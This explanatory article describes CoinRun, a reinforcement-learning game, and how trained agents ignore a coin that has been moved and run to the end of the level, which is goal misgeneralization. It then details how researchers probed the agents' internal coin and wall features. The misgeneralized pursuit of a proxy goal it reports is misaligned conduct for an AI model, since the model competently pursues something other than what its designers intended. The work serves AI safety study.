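# What CoinRun Agents That Ignore the Coin Represent Inside

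## The game, the agent and the coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game for research on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers at OpenAI built it to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen before. The agent earns its reward by touching a coin, which in training is always at the right-hand end of the level. CoinRun later became a standard example in AI safety because an agent that has mastered the game will usually run straight past a coin placed anywhere else. The neural networks that control these agents are small enough to analyze in detail, and researchers have examined their internals for signs of what the agents had learned to pursue.

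### The rules and the levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) describe CoinRun's rules in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Along the way, stationary buzzsaws, enemies that move back and forth, and chasms with lava at the bottom can all kill the character. There are also boxes, which the character can walk past or stand on. The only reward is a fixed amount for touching the coin, so the character gets nothing for staying alive or moving right. An episode, meaning one attempt at one level, ends when the character touches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. The average episode lasts about 100 steps, according to OpenAI's web article on the same work, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*.

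At each step, the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character. The image shows only part of the level, so the coin comes into view only towards the end.

A program generates every level from a seed, a number that fixes all the random choices, so the same seed always yields the same level. There are 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion. The generator first randomly picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. Levels also vary in appearance. *Network Randomization* (2019) lists 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 characters and 9 moving obstacles.

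The levels vary this much because agents can memorise a small set of them. When Cobbe, Klimov and their co-authors trained a network on only 100 levels, it completed 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. With an unlimited supply of levels, the same type of network completed 98% of both training levels and new ones. An agent trained on enough levels therefore learns skills at running, jumping and dodging that it can use on levels it has never seen. The generator varies almost everything an agent could memorise, but it always puts the coin at the end.

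There are two versions of CoinRun. The second is one of the 16 games in the Procgen Benchmark, introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). It keeps the aim and dangers of the original, but the main change is that it no longer displays the character's velocity. The original painted two small squares in the top left corner of the image, one shaded to show horizontal velocity and the other vertical. A player needs to know the velocity to time a jump well, and a single still image does not otherwise show it. Cobbe and colleagues say that removing the squares makes the game significantly harder.

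### Three goals that earn the same reward

The *intended goal* is what the agent is rewarded for, here touching the coin. In training, the coin stands next to the *end wall*, a tall wall that closes off the level on the right. An agent could therefore learn to get the coin, reach the end wall, or keep moving right. Each of these takes the character over the same saws and chasms to the same spot, where it touches the coin and the episode ends with full reward. During training, the agent never meets a situation that would distinguish the three, such as having a coin behind it, reaching an end wall with no coin beside it, or walking past a coin and seeing what happens next.

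Training usually discounts later reward, in CoinRun by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a coin 50 steps away is worth about 95% of its full reward and one 500 steps away about 61%. This discount encourages speed equally whether the agent is after the coin, heading for the wall or simply heading right.

Reaching the end wall and moving right are *proxies*, which coincide with the intended goal in training but can diverge from it later. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, for example because it depends on simpler image features or gives more frequent feedback. They think "move right" is such a case. This is plausible because moving right does not require recognising any object, but the reward alone could not have determined which goal the agent learned.

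Langosco and colleagues built *moved-coin levels*, in which the coin is at a random reachable place, to see which goal an agent had learned. Their agents usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles as well as before. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent with the same amount of training that ended up jumping repeatedly against the right-hand wall, with the coin visible behind the agent.

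Moving the coin shows that such an agent is not reliably seeking coins, but not whether it is heading for the wall or just heading right, because both lead to the same place.

This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) still uses the term in essentially this sense. Goal misgeneralization differs from breakdown, in which an agent in an unfamiliar setting gets stuck or flails. It also differs from failures caused by a badly chosen reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates this with CoinRun, where the agent gets the reward if and only if it collects the coin, so the reward was specified correctly.

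Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal definition, which compares two explanations of a path τ that the agent has taken through a level. One explanation is that something was pursuing a reward:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions R.

Here η(R) is the prior weight of each reward function, and P(τ | R) is the chance that an agent pursuing R would take that path. The rival explanation is that a "device" produced the path, a fixed rule from observations to actions with no aim behind it:

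P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d.

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting but the agent explanation still fits its paths better, on average, than the device explanation. The team tested this definition on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The calculated probability that an agent had made the path was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old location and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger worlds, and the team did not do it for CoinRun, where they judged the agent by watching what it does.

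*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that is not limited to reinforcement learning. The system's behaviour in the new setting must be consistent with some other goal, meaning that it performs that other task well. The system must also be capable of the intended task there, which provisionally means that a little further tuning would make it do the task well. An agent that was unable to get the coin would therefore have a capability problem rather than a goal problem.

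Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their definition does not require the system to have an internal representation of a goal. The agent-and-device test, which uses only paths, does not require one either. So saying that a CoinRun agent has misgeneralized its goal describes how it behaves. It leaves open whether anything in the agent's network represents a coin, a wall or a direction, and whether any such representation influences where the character goes.

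### One image in, two outputs

The agent's network takes in one image. Its convolutional layers scan the image with small filters, and each layer passes on a set of maps that record where certain patterns occur. The network computes two outputs from these maps. The *actor*, also called the policy, gives a probability to each available action, and the game carries out an action drawn from those probabilities. The *critic* gives the *value estimate*, a single number that predicts the discounted reward still to come. Because the coin is the only source of reward, the value estimate in CoinRun amounts to the chance of getting the coin, reduced slightly for the time it will take. For an agent that is certain to succeed in 100 steps, the correct value is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90 of the reward.

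The training method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. The agent plays for a while, and the algorithm then works out for every step whether things went better or worse than the critic had predicted. The basic quantity is

δ = r + γV(next image) − V(current image),

where r is the reward at that step, γ is the discount factor and V is the value estimate. Suppose the character clears a buzzsaw and the value estimate rises from 0.90 to 0.95. No reward has arrived, so δ = 0 + 0.999 × 0.95 − 0.90, or about 0.05. The algorithm adds up the δ of this step and of the steps that follow, with shrinking weights, to get the *advantage* A of the action. A positive advantage makes the action more probable in similar situations, and a negative one makes it less so.

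PPO's own contribution is a brake on these changes. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, the algorithm maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. An update gains nothing by pushing a good action's probability more than 20% above its old level, and so one lucky run cannot overturn the policy. Meanwhile the critic learns from its errors: the algorithm reduces the squared difference between the value estimate and a target that it computes from the rewards that followed. When actor and critic share layers, a single combined objective trains both, with a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied.

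CoinRun gives a reward only once, on the last step of a successful episode. On every other step the reward is zero, so the actor learns from changes in the critic's value estimate. If the critic assigns high values to images of the end wall, the actor will learn to favor actions that bring the wall into view. The critic can influence the actor this way throughout training.

When the trained agent plays, the network's critic still computes a value estimate for each image, but nothing uses it to choose an action. A programmer could delete that output without changing any of the agent's moves. Tracing the value estimate back to a coin in the image therefore doesn't by itself explain anything the character does.

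*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes shared layers with separate policy and value outputs as common practice when agents learn from images. What the layers learn for one output can help the other, but the two objectives can also conflict. A researcher who finds a coin detector in a shared layer cannot tell from that alone whether the network learned it for the policy output, the value output or both.

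### The 2020 agent and the 2022 agents

Most of what researchers know about the inside of CoinRun agents comes from two sets of networks. Jacob Hilton and colleagues trained the *2020 agent* on the original game and designed its network to be easy to study. They started with the network from IMPALA, an earlier reinforcement-learning system, reduced the number of convolutional layers, and removed the residual connections, which are shortcuts that let information skip a layer. The final layer has ten units, nine for the actions and one for the value estimate, so the actor and critic share all earlier layers. The agent failed about one level in 200.

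The *2022 agents* are the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained on the Procgen version and first described in 2021. They use the IMPALA design without its memory, and have separate actor and critic networks on top of the shared convolutional layers.

| | 2020 agent | 2022 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the game | Original CoinRun | Procgen CoinRun |
| Speed of the character | Two squares in the top left of the image | Not painted on the image |
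| Network | Five convolutional layers, no residual connections | IMPALA network with residual connections |
| Training levels | A newly generated level each time | 100,000 |
| Training steps | About 2 billion | 200 million |

Neither kind of network has a memory, and each works from one image at a time. This matters little for the 2020 agent, since the squares show its speed. The 2022 agents lack that information, and they had a tenth as much training.

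The well-known features that respond to coins, walls and buzzsaws come from the 2020 agent, while the main experiments on moved coins used the 2022 agents. These agents differ in network, game version and length of training, so a finding about one need not hold for the other. The 2020 agent, with its coin detector, could even have turned out to go after coins wherever they were.

In 2021, members of the team behind the 2022 agents ran the published 2020 network in their modified game with moved coins. Like their own agents, it ignored the coin and went on to the right-hand end, unless it ran into the coin by accident. They reported neither the number of levels nor a success rate, so this check can't be used to compare how often the 2020 agent and the others miss coins. But it does mean that a single network contains the coin detector and also habitually runs past coins.

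## How the coin, wall and buzzsaw features were found

The team behind the 2020 agent found the agent's coin detector in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, known as layer 2b. This layer produces 32 maps, called *channels*. The numbers in them, called activations, measure how strongly each filter responds at each position. Because layer 2b works on the output of earlier layers, each position depends on a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, a little over a third of the image's width. This is large enough to hold a coin and whatever is next to it.

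Activations come without labels, so a researcher has to find out what makes a channel respond before calling it a coin detector. In this kind of work, a *feature* is a direction in a layer's activations (a particular mix of channels) that responds to something a person can recognise in the image.

### Clouds of colour

The team began with *gradient-based feature visualization*, which works well on networks that classify photographs. A program starts from an image x of random noise and calculates how a small change in each pixel would change the activation a of the chosen unit. It then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation:

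x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions the image should show what the unit responds to. In GoogLeNet, a well-known photograph classifier, this produces detailed patterns that people can often interpret. In the CoinRun network it produced featureless clouds of colour. Only in the first layer, which does little more than pick out edges and colours, did the images look comparable to those from GoogLeNet.

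The team tried several changes to the method, but none noticeably improved the pictures. A standard remedy is to shift the image randomly by a few pixels between steps, so that the result does not depend on exact pixel positions, and they tried both larger and smaller shifts. The clouds tended towards extreme colours such as pure magenta or cyan, so the team added a penalty on strong activations in the first layer, but this only shrank the garish region. They also changed the objective to look for images that matched the activations of a real reference image, or that excited a mix of channels instead of a single one. Finally, they retrained the network on a version of the game with computer-generated sprites (the small pictures used for the game's objects), added noise to the images, and briefly tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it.

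Their explanation is that CoinRun demands little visual ability. The game has few sprites, so a few pixels in the right arrangement are enough to tell a coin from a saw, and a filter that detects them will work on any image from the game. But a 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, and game images are a tiny fraction of the possible images. Gradient ascent can produce any of these, including images with patterns that never occur in the game but make the same filter respond strongly.

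The experiment with new sprites doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, because adding more sprites should have made such shortcuts less useful. The team answered that simple shortcuts were still enough to solve the modified game.

*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) also reports that common visualization techniques often give poor results when applied directly to game-playing agents. Its solution was to use a generative model, a second network that learns to produce images of the game, to give the agent more realistic inputs.

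Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, later optimised images for networks that predict CoinRun's reward from two successive frames. These networks choose no actions, so the result is more relevant to the method than to the agent. Touching the coin earns 10 points, but one network predicted rewards of between 200 and 1,200 for the optimised images. These images showed high-contrast shapes that were pink in one frame and cyan in the next. A plain pink frame followed by a plain cyan one did not get a high prediction, and scrambling the pixels of the optimised images typically cut the prediction to between 2 and 18. Filan concluded that the network was not relying on an extremely simple pixel-level cue, though most of what it did rely on remained unknown. This is compatible with the 2020 team's account, because scrambling also destroys small arrangements of pixels.

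### From game images to sixteen directions

The method that worked uses real images only. *Dataset-example visualization* describes a feature by the patches of actual game images that activate it most.

While the agent plays, a program occasionally saves a frame until it has a few thousand. The network processes each frame through layer 2b, and the program puts the resulting activations in a table with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each of the 32 channels. The table has a million rows or more, and the rest of the calculation ignores where in the frame each row came from.

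*Non-negative matrix factorization* (NMF) then summarises the 32 columns by a smaller number of directions, here 16. If A is the long table, the program searches for two smaller tables, W and H, with no negative entries, such that

A ≈ WH.

Each row of H is a direction, a list of 32 channel strengths. Each row of W lists how much of each of the 16 directions to add together to best approximate one row of A. The method suits this layer because the network sets negative activations to zero, so A has no negative entries either.

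In a made-up example with three channels and four positions, the two directions are P = (2, 0, 1) and Q = (0, 3, 1).

| What the patch shows | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Amount of P | Amount of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Buzzsaw | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin beside a buzzsaw | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Empty background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, one part of P plus two parts of Q gives (2, 0, 1) + (0, 6, 2) = (2, 6, 3), which matches the activations of the three channels. The program receives only those three columns and must compute both the directions and the amounts. Channel 3 responds to both coins and saws, so it would be hard to name by itself, but P and Q separate the two objects. The amounts cannot be negative, so one direction cannot cancel another, and each tends to represent something present in the patch.

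In the 2020 agent, almost all the weight of each direction was on one of the 32 channels. NMF therefore did less unmixing than in the made-up case and mostly picked out the channels that mattered.

For each direction, the program next finds the positions with the strongest response and displays the patch of the game image around each. It limits how many examples can come from the same position to keep the examples varied. A person then looks at the patches and labels the direction.

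This worked much better in layer 2b than in the other layers. The team thought the main reason was that the network had 5 convolutional layers instead of 12, so the object features gathered in a single layer rather than being spread over several and mixed with features that were harder to read. The 2022 agents kept the deeper design, so any object features they have may not be in a single layer.

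### A coin, some saws and two kinds of wall

The team labelled the 16 directions by hand. Grouped by subject, the labels are:

| Subject | Labels |
|---|---|
| Walls and steps | Short left-facing wall; long left-facing wall; step |
| Platforms | Left end (two directions); right end (two directions); left end or bottom/right of screen, with a question mark |
| Boxes | Left edge; top left corner |
| Hazards and characters | Buzzsaw; buzzsaw or platform; agent or enemy moving right |
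| Coin | Coin |
| Screen | Velocity squares or left edge; top/right edge |

Ten of the sixteen features are for walls, platforms and boxes, which makes sense in a game that consists largely of well-timed jumps. Only one is for coins. None is for lava or enemies moving left, although a feature for those enemies appeared when the team applied NMF to contributions to the value estimate instead of to activations.

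A left-facing wall blocks a character coming from the left, and the end wall is a long left-facing wall. A possible detector of the end wall was therefore visible in 2020, before anyone had published the moved-coin experiments. However, the label describes only the wall's shape. A patch of 24 by 24 pixels can show that a wall is tall, but not that the level ends there, and the displayed patches do not rule out that other tall obstacles activate the same direction.

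Layer 2b contained a signal for the coin and another for something very like the end wall. An agent could use either to recognise that it was about to succeed, so finding both in the same layer does not favour either account of the agent's goal.

### A coin detector on one side of the screen

Objects in CoinRun images, such as the character and the velocity squares, appear in particular places far more consistently than objects in photographs do. One channel can therefore respond to unrelated things in different parts of the image, and an ordinary selection of the patches that activate it most strongly may not show this.

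To check for this, the team made a map of the coin feature. For each position, a program found the frame in which the feature responded most strongly there and placed the matching patch of that frame on the map. It left the map nearly transparent where even the strongest response was weak.

The left half of the map is mostly blank because in training the coin is always ahead of the character, so it never appears in the left half of the image. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so a coin on the left should activate the channel about as strongly as one on the right, as long as the surrounding pixels are the same and the edge of the image is not too close. In moved-coin levels the coin no longer stands beside the end wall, and the map doesn't show how much this change in surroundings affects the activation.

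The feature also responds strongly to the horizontal velocity square in the top left corner when it is white, which means the character is moving right at full speed. The network can use one channel for both coins and velocity without confusing them because coins do not appear in that corner, the velocity square appears nowhere else, and the later dense layers can weight signals differently depending on their position in the image.

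The label "coin detector" therefore fits what the feature does on the right-hand side of the screen, but not in the corner. Averaging the channel over the whole image will mix up the presence of a coin with the speed of the character. Switching the channel off would remove both the coin signal and the speed reading, so a change in how the agent played would not prove that coins had mattered to it.

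The overlap in the map does not show that the network treats "coin" and "moving right" as the same thing, even though this agent runs right and ignores coins. A filter tuned to a few bright pixels might respond to both a coin and a white square because they look alike at that scale.

### Why the strongest examples can mislead

The patches that activate a feature most strongly may not be typical of what it responds to. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1.0 for the edge of a platform and 1.3 if a buzzsaw is also nearby, and 5% of platform edges have a buzzsaw nearby. The top-ranked patches will then all contain a buzzsaw, and a person will probably label the feature "buzzsaw", even though 95% of the platform edges it responds to have no buzzsaw nearby.

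Something like this seems to have happened with the feature labelled "buzzsaw or platform". All of its displayed patches contain buzzsaws, but when the agent plays, the feature often responds to platforms without buzzsaws. This is visible in the team's interactive display, which shows the features frame by frame, but not in the strongest patches alone.

The coin label is open to the same doubt. In training images, a patch centred on a coin usually includes part of the end wall, so a feature that responded mainly to the foot of the wall, and slightly more when a coin was present, could have a coin in every one of its strongest patches. A researcher can tell whether a feature responds to buzzsaws or platforms by also checking its weaker responses, because the game often shows one without the other. This helps only partly with the coin, because training images show higher parts of the end wall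 without a coin but never show a coin far from the wall. Testing the feature on such a coin requires a changed game, and in 2021 researchers repeated the analysis on moved-coin levels.

### The diversity hypothesis

The team also suggested why readable features appeared in layer 2b and were so hard to find elsewhere. Their *diversity hypothesis* is that such features usually form at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level.

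The levels of abstraction go roughly from pixels to objects to the rules of the game. CoinRun's generator creates endless arrangements of objects, but the objects come from a small set of pictures and the rules never change. Layer 2b locates objects, so it matches the level at which the game varies. The earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorised combinations of colours, and the later layers' features seemed to be mixtures of several objects that the team could not decipher.

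The "only when" half of the hypothesis is based on overfitting. If training has little variety, a network can succeed by using cues that happen to work on its training examples, and there is no reason to expect a person to recognise those cues. The other half is weaker, as the team acknowledged, because varied training produces a feature only if that feature is also useful for the task.

To test the idea, the team trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two for each number of levels. Two researchers then judged eight features from each network without being told how many levels it had trained on. They considered how consistently a feature focused on the same kind of object and whether its contribution to the value estimate made sense. A feature that gave weight to background scenery, for example, would count as less interpretable. The table gives the average for the two networks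 and, for the features, the average and range of the four ratings.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All 14 networks completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so the differences between them are not due to some failing to learn the game. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through the level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

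Networks trained on more levels generally had features that were easier to interpret, but nearly all the improvement came between 1,000 and 30,000 training levels. Between 100 and 1,000, the networks got better at levels they hadn't seen without their features becoming easier to interpret. The raters could disagree sharply. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%.

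The team also acknowledged that the judgements were subjective. The raters could partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value estimate, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which may have introduced selection bias. The team described the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven". They saw the failed attempt to improve the gradient-based pictures with new sprites as another reason to think the hypothesis might need refining.

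The experiment varied the number of layouts each network was trained on, but the coin was next to the end wall in every layout. The diversity hypothesis gives reason to expect a readable coin feature, because the positions of objects vary, but no reason to expect a readable feature for the goal, because the goal's place in the level is fixed.

### Sparse autoencoders

In 2020 researchers did not yet have what has since become a standard tool for finding features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a *sparse autoencoder* to extract a large number of interpretable features from a small language model. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns to reproduce the activations x of some layer by way of a wider layer f, most of whose units are zero at any one time. In a common version,

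f = ReLU(Ex + b) and x̂ = Df + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, and the second keeps the number of active units low. The columns of D are the feature directions. Like NMF, a sparse autoencoder reconstructs each set of activations by adding non-negative multiples of feature directions. But the 2020 team used NMF to reduce 32 channels to 16 directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder typically has several times as many directions as the layer has channels. When a network has more features than channels, some features share channels, and a sparse autoencoder can use its extra directions to separate them.

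No known study applies sparse autoencoders to a CoinRun agent. The nearest case is *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, which examines an agent for Heist, another Procgen game, where the character collects coloured keys to open locks and reach a gem. Its network follows the design of the 2020 agent. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all the keys and to the gem, at a different strength for each. Separate features might have been sharing these channels, and sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such features. The autoencoders had four times as many units as the layer had channels and reproduced its activations almost perfectly, but they showed the same shared responses and no further interpretable structure.

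That result applies only to the later layers of one agent in one game. In the Heist agent's first convolutional layer, some individual channels identified a particular key or the gem with more than 90% accuracy, so that layer had dedicated object detectors. The CoinRun agent's readable features were also in an earlier layer than the features the team could not decipher.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), which studied an agent for a puzzle game about pushing boxes, also found that sparse autoencoders added little to what single channels already showed. All the interpretable features the autoencoders found were already present in individual channels. For features linked to the agent's actions, the channels' F1 scores were 5.9% better on average. The F1 score combines the share of a detector's responses that are correct and the share of true cases it catches.

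DuPlessie, in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, trained sparse autoencoders on 24 networks that play Ms. Pac-Man. Many of the features looked interpretable, but about 70–85% of the 2,048 units in each autoencoder never activated. That leaves roughly 300 to 600 working features for a layer of 512 neurons, so most of the autoencoder's extra width went unused.

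There is little reason to expect a sparse autoencoder to reveal much that NMF missed in layer 2b of the 2020 agent, since the NMF directions were already close to single channels. The later layers would be a better place to try one, because the 2020 team found only mixtures they could not read there. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) also reports signs that the late-layer state of a different CoinRun agent did not represent the coin at all.

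## What the features contribute to the value estimate

A network can have a feature that responds to coins but not use it. To find out which features of layer 2b affected the 2020 agent's value estimate, the team that built the agent used *attribution*, which divides a network's output among the activations that contributed to it. They interpreted positive contributions as "good news" that makes success look more likely, and negative ones as "bad news".

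### Integrated gradients

Layer 2b divides the network into two parts. The first part, A, turns an image x into the layer's activations, and the second, F, turns those activations into the value estimate:

V(x) = F(A(x)).

Let a stand for A(x) and aᵢ for a single activation, meaning one channel at one position. The simplest attribution multiplies aᵢ by the slope ∂F/∂aᵢ, the rate at which the value estimate changes with that activation. But the slope at the current activation can differ greatly from the slope at the values leading up to it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the simple method attributes nothing to x, even though x alone produced the rise. A value estimate could easily have flat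 stretches like this, because the chance of getting the coin cannot exceed 1.

Their alternative, which the 2020 team adopted, is *integrated gradients*. It starts with every activation at zero and raises them all in proportion until they reach a. At a fraction α of the way, the activations are αa. The contribution of activation i is its final size times its average slope along this line:

Cᵢ = aᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα.

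These contributions obey a sum rule. As α grows, each activation changes at the rate aᵢ, so by the chain rule

dF(αa)/dα = Σ aᵢ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa).

Integrating from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(a) − F(0) on the left and the sum of all the contributions on the right. Since F(a) is the value estimate,

Σ Cᵢ = V(x) − F(0).

A made-up example with two features shows how this works. Let c be the strength of a coin signal and s that of a buzzsaw signal, and suppose

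F(c, s) = 0.90 + 0.03c − 0.02cs.

The coin raises the estimate, and a saw takes away part of that rise. For an image with c = 2 and s = 1, the value estimate is 0.90 + 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.92, which leaves 0.02 to divide between the two. Along the line the signals are 2α and α, so

C(coin) = 2 ∫₀¹ (0.03 − 0.02α) dα = 0.04,

C(saw) = 1 ∫₀¹ (−0.04α) dα = −0.02.

| Method | Coin | Buzzsaw | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
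| Final slope times activation | 0.020 | −0.040 | −0.020 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | 0.040 | −0.020 | 0.020 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 0.038 | −0.022 | 0.016 |

The simple method's contributions sum to a loss, although the estimate went up. The last row replaces the integral with an average over α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, as the 2020 team did. In this example, the resulting sum is a fifth too small. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, and they advise checking the sum against the true difference. The error from using ten points for the CoinRun network depends on how sharply the network's slopes change along the line.

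The contributions also depend on the starting point. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one where the output is close to zero, such as a black image for a photograph classifier, so that the contributions divide up the whole output. In the CoinRun network, the estimate at the starting point, F(0), was about as large as the average value estimate, so the contributions divide up only the difference from a fairly typical estimate. If F(0) were 0.90, the contributions would sum to 0.05 for an estimate of 0.95 and to −0.05 for an estimate of 0.85. Most of the expected reward is already in F(0), so a small contribution from the coin doesn't mean that the network predicts little reward from coins.

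### Other ways to divide the same total

The sum rule doesn't determine how the total is divided among the features, because the contributions add up correctly along any reasonably smooth path between the two end points, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. They also describe *conductance*, an alternative for hidden layers that gradually brightens the image from black and follows the resulting activations. The 2020 team instead drew a straight line through the activations, which can pass through combinations that no image would produce. Conductance avoids this problem, but its half-dark images are nothing like what the agent sees in the game.

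Sundararajan and colleagues describe an example in which two methods give different answers. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first input rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients credits the entire increase in output to the first input. A method from economics, which raises the inputs one at a time and averages over the possible orders, credits half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

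A critic could raise its value estimate only when it detects both the coin and the end wall. Integrated gradients would then credit the rise to whichever signal was weaker, though neither could have produced it alone. Nothing suggests that the 2020 agent's critic is this extreme, but a large contribution from the coin would still not prove that the coin was enough on its own to raise the estimate. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explain interactions between inputs.

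### Four directions, none of them a wall

Attribution produces a number for every channel at every position in the layer, which is far too many to read. The team summarised these numbers with NMF, the factorization they had also used on the activations. NMF on attributions gives weight to a channel only where its response changes the value estimate, whereas NMF on activations finds what the channels respond to most, even if the rest of the network doesn't use it.

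NMF needs non-negative numbers, but contributions can be negative, so the team split each row of the table into two, one with the positive parts and one with the sizes of the negative parts. For example, a row with contributions of 0.03 and −0.02 becomes the rows (0.03, 0) and (0, 0.02). The factorization then finds directions that can raise the value estimate in one frame and lower it in another. As with the activations, each direction was close to a single channel.

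When the team asked for only four directions, they got these:

- buzzsaw
- coin
- enemy moving left
- agent or enemy moving right

The first four directions on the activation-based list are a short left-facing wall, the velocity squares or left edge of the screen, a long left-facing wall, and the left end of a platform. The attribution-based list instead starts with the coin and the dangers, and leaves out the walls. This suggests that the critic relied on the coin in training, perhaps more than on the end wall.

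That second conclusion would be too strong. With four directions for 32 channels, NMF keeps whatever accounts for most of the contributions across a few thousand frames, and only some of those frames show the end of the level. A wall channel could matter a great deal in those frames and still not appear among the four directions. The coin also appears only at the end, so its place among the four suggests that its channel makes large contributions. But that channel also responds to the velocity square, so some of its contributions may come from speed, and the team gives no separate totals for the two.

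The full version of the team's interactive display shows eight directions. The team says the network uses obstacles, coins, enemies "and more" to compute the value estimate. They don't mention the end wall, but it could count as an obstacle or as part of the "more".

Within a single frame, most of the contribution came from a few combinations of position and channel. In the team's hand-picked example, the ten largest accounted for more than 80% of the total, ignoring signs. This fits their view that a few pixels are enough to identify an object. Their interactive display spread each contribution over nearby positions so that viewers could judge its size by the area it covered.

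### A background shape mistaken for a coin

The team also looked for moments when the critic was wrong. They computed the advantage of each action, as in training, and picked out steps where it was unusually high or low. At these steps, either something unexpected happened in the game or the value estimate was off.

At one point the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall as a coin. When such an error ends and the estimate drops back to 95%, δ, the basic quantity in the advantage calculation, is about −0.03, so the step looks like a setback although nothing bad has happened to the character.

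This accident is the closest the team came to an experiment on the coin. The network received coin-like pixels without a coin, and its value estimate rose by three of the remaining five points. If the critic responded only to the wall, its estimate should not have jumped at that moment, unless the wall had just come into view. This is therefore fairly good evidence that something coin-like raises the estimate.

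The error doesn't show that a coin would raise the value estimate anywhere in the level. The shape was beside a wall, like every coin in training, so a feature that responds only to yellowish pixels and a wall together would have made the same mistake. The team also reports that the error was too brief to affect the agent's actions. Because it lasted only one step, this is weak evidence about whether the policy uses the coin feature.

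In another case the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% for one step. The character, coloured grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, looked enough like a buzzsaw to activate the buzzsaw feature. The image also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the drop came from the character.

Attribution was odd in that frame, with most features making large positive and large negative contributions at once. In such unusual frames, a considerable part of the attribution also often lay outside all the NMF directions, and the team's display shows this part as a separate "residual". The team had no good explanation for these results. One possible reason for the residual is that NMF weights all frames equally, so rare ones have little influence on the directions it finds. This matters for using the method on moved-coin levels, because a coin in the middle of a level was also absent from training.

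### One plus one, or three minus one

Most contributions had the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies, but there were exceptions even in ordinary frames. For example, the buzzsaw channel made a positive contribution at one position and a negative one right next to it.

Their best guess was *collinearity*, the statistical term for signals that rise and fall together. If two signals always appear together, only their combined effect influences the training error, so the network can divide that effect between them in any way. The team illustrated this with the coin and the long wall, which both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

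By the same arithmetic, it could add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. The table includes this third division and shows what each division would mean if the coin and the wall were apart. The third row and the last two columns are illustrative and weren't measured from the agent.

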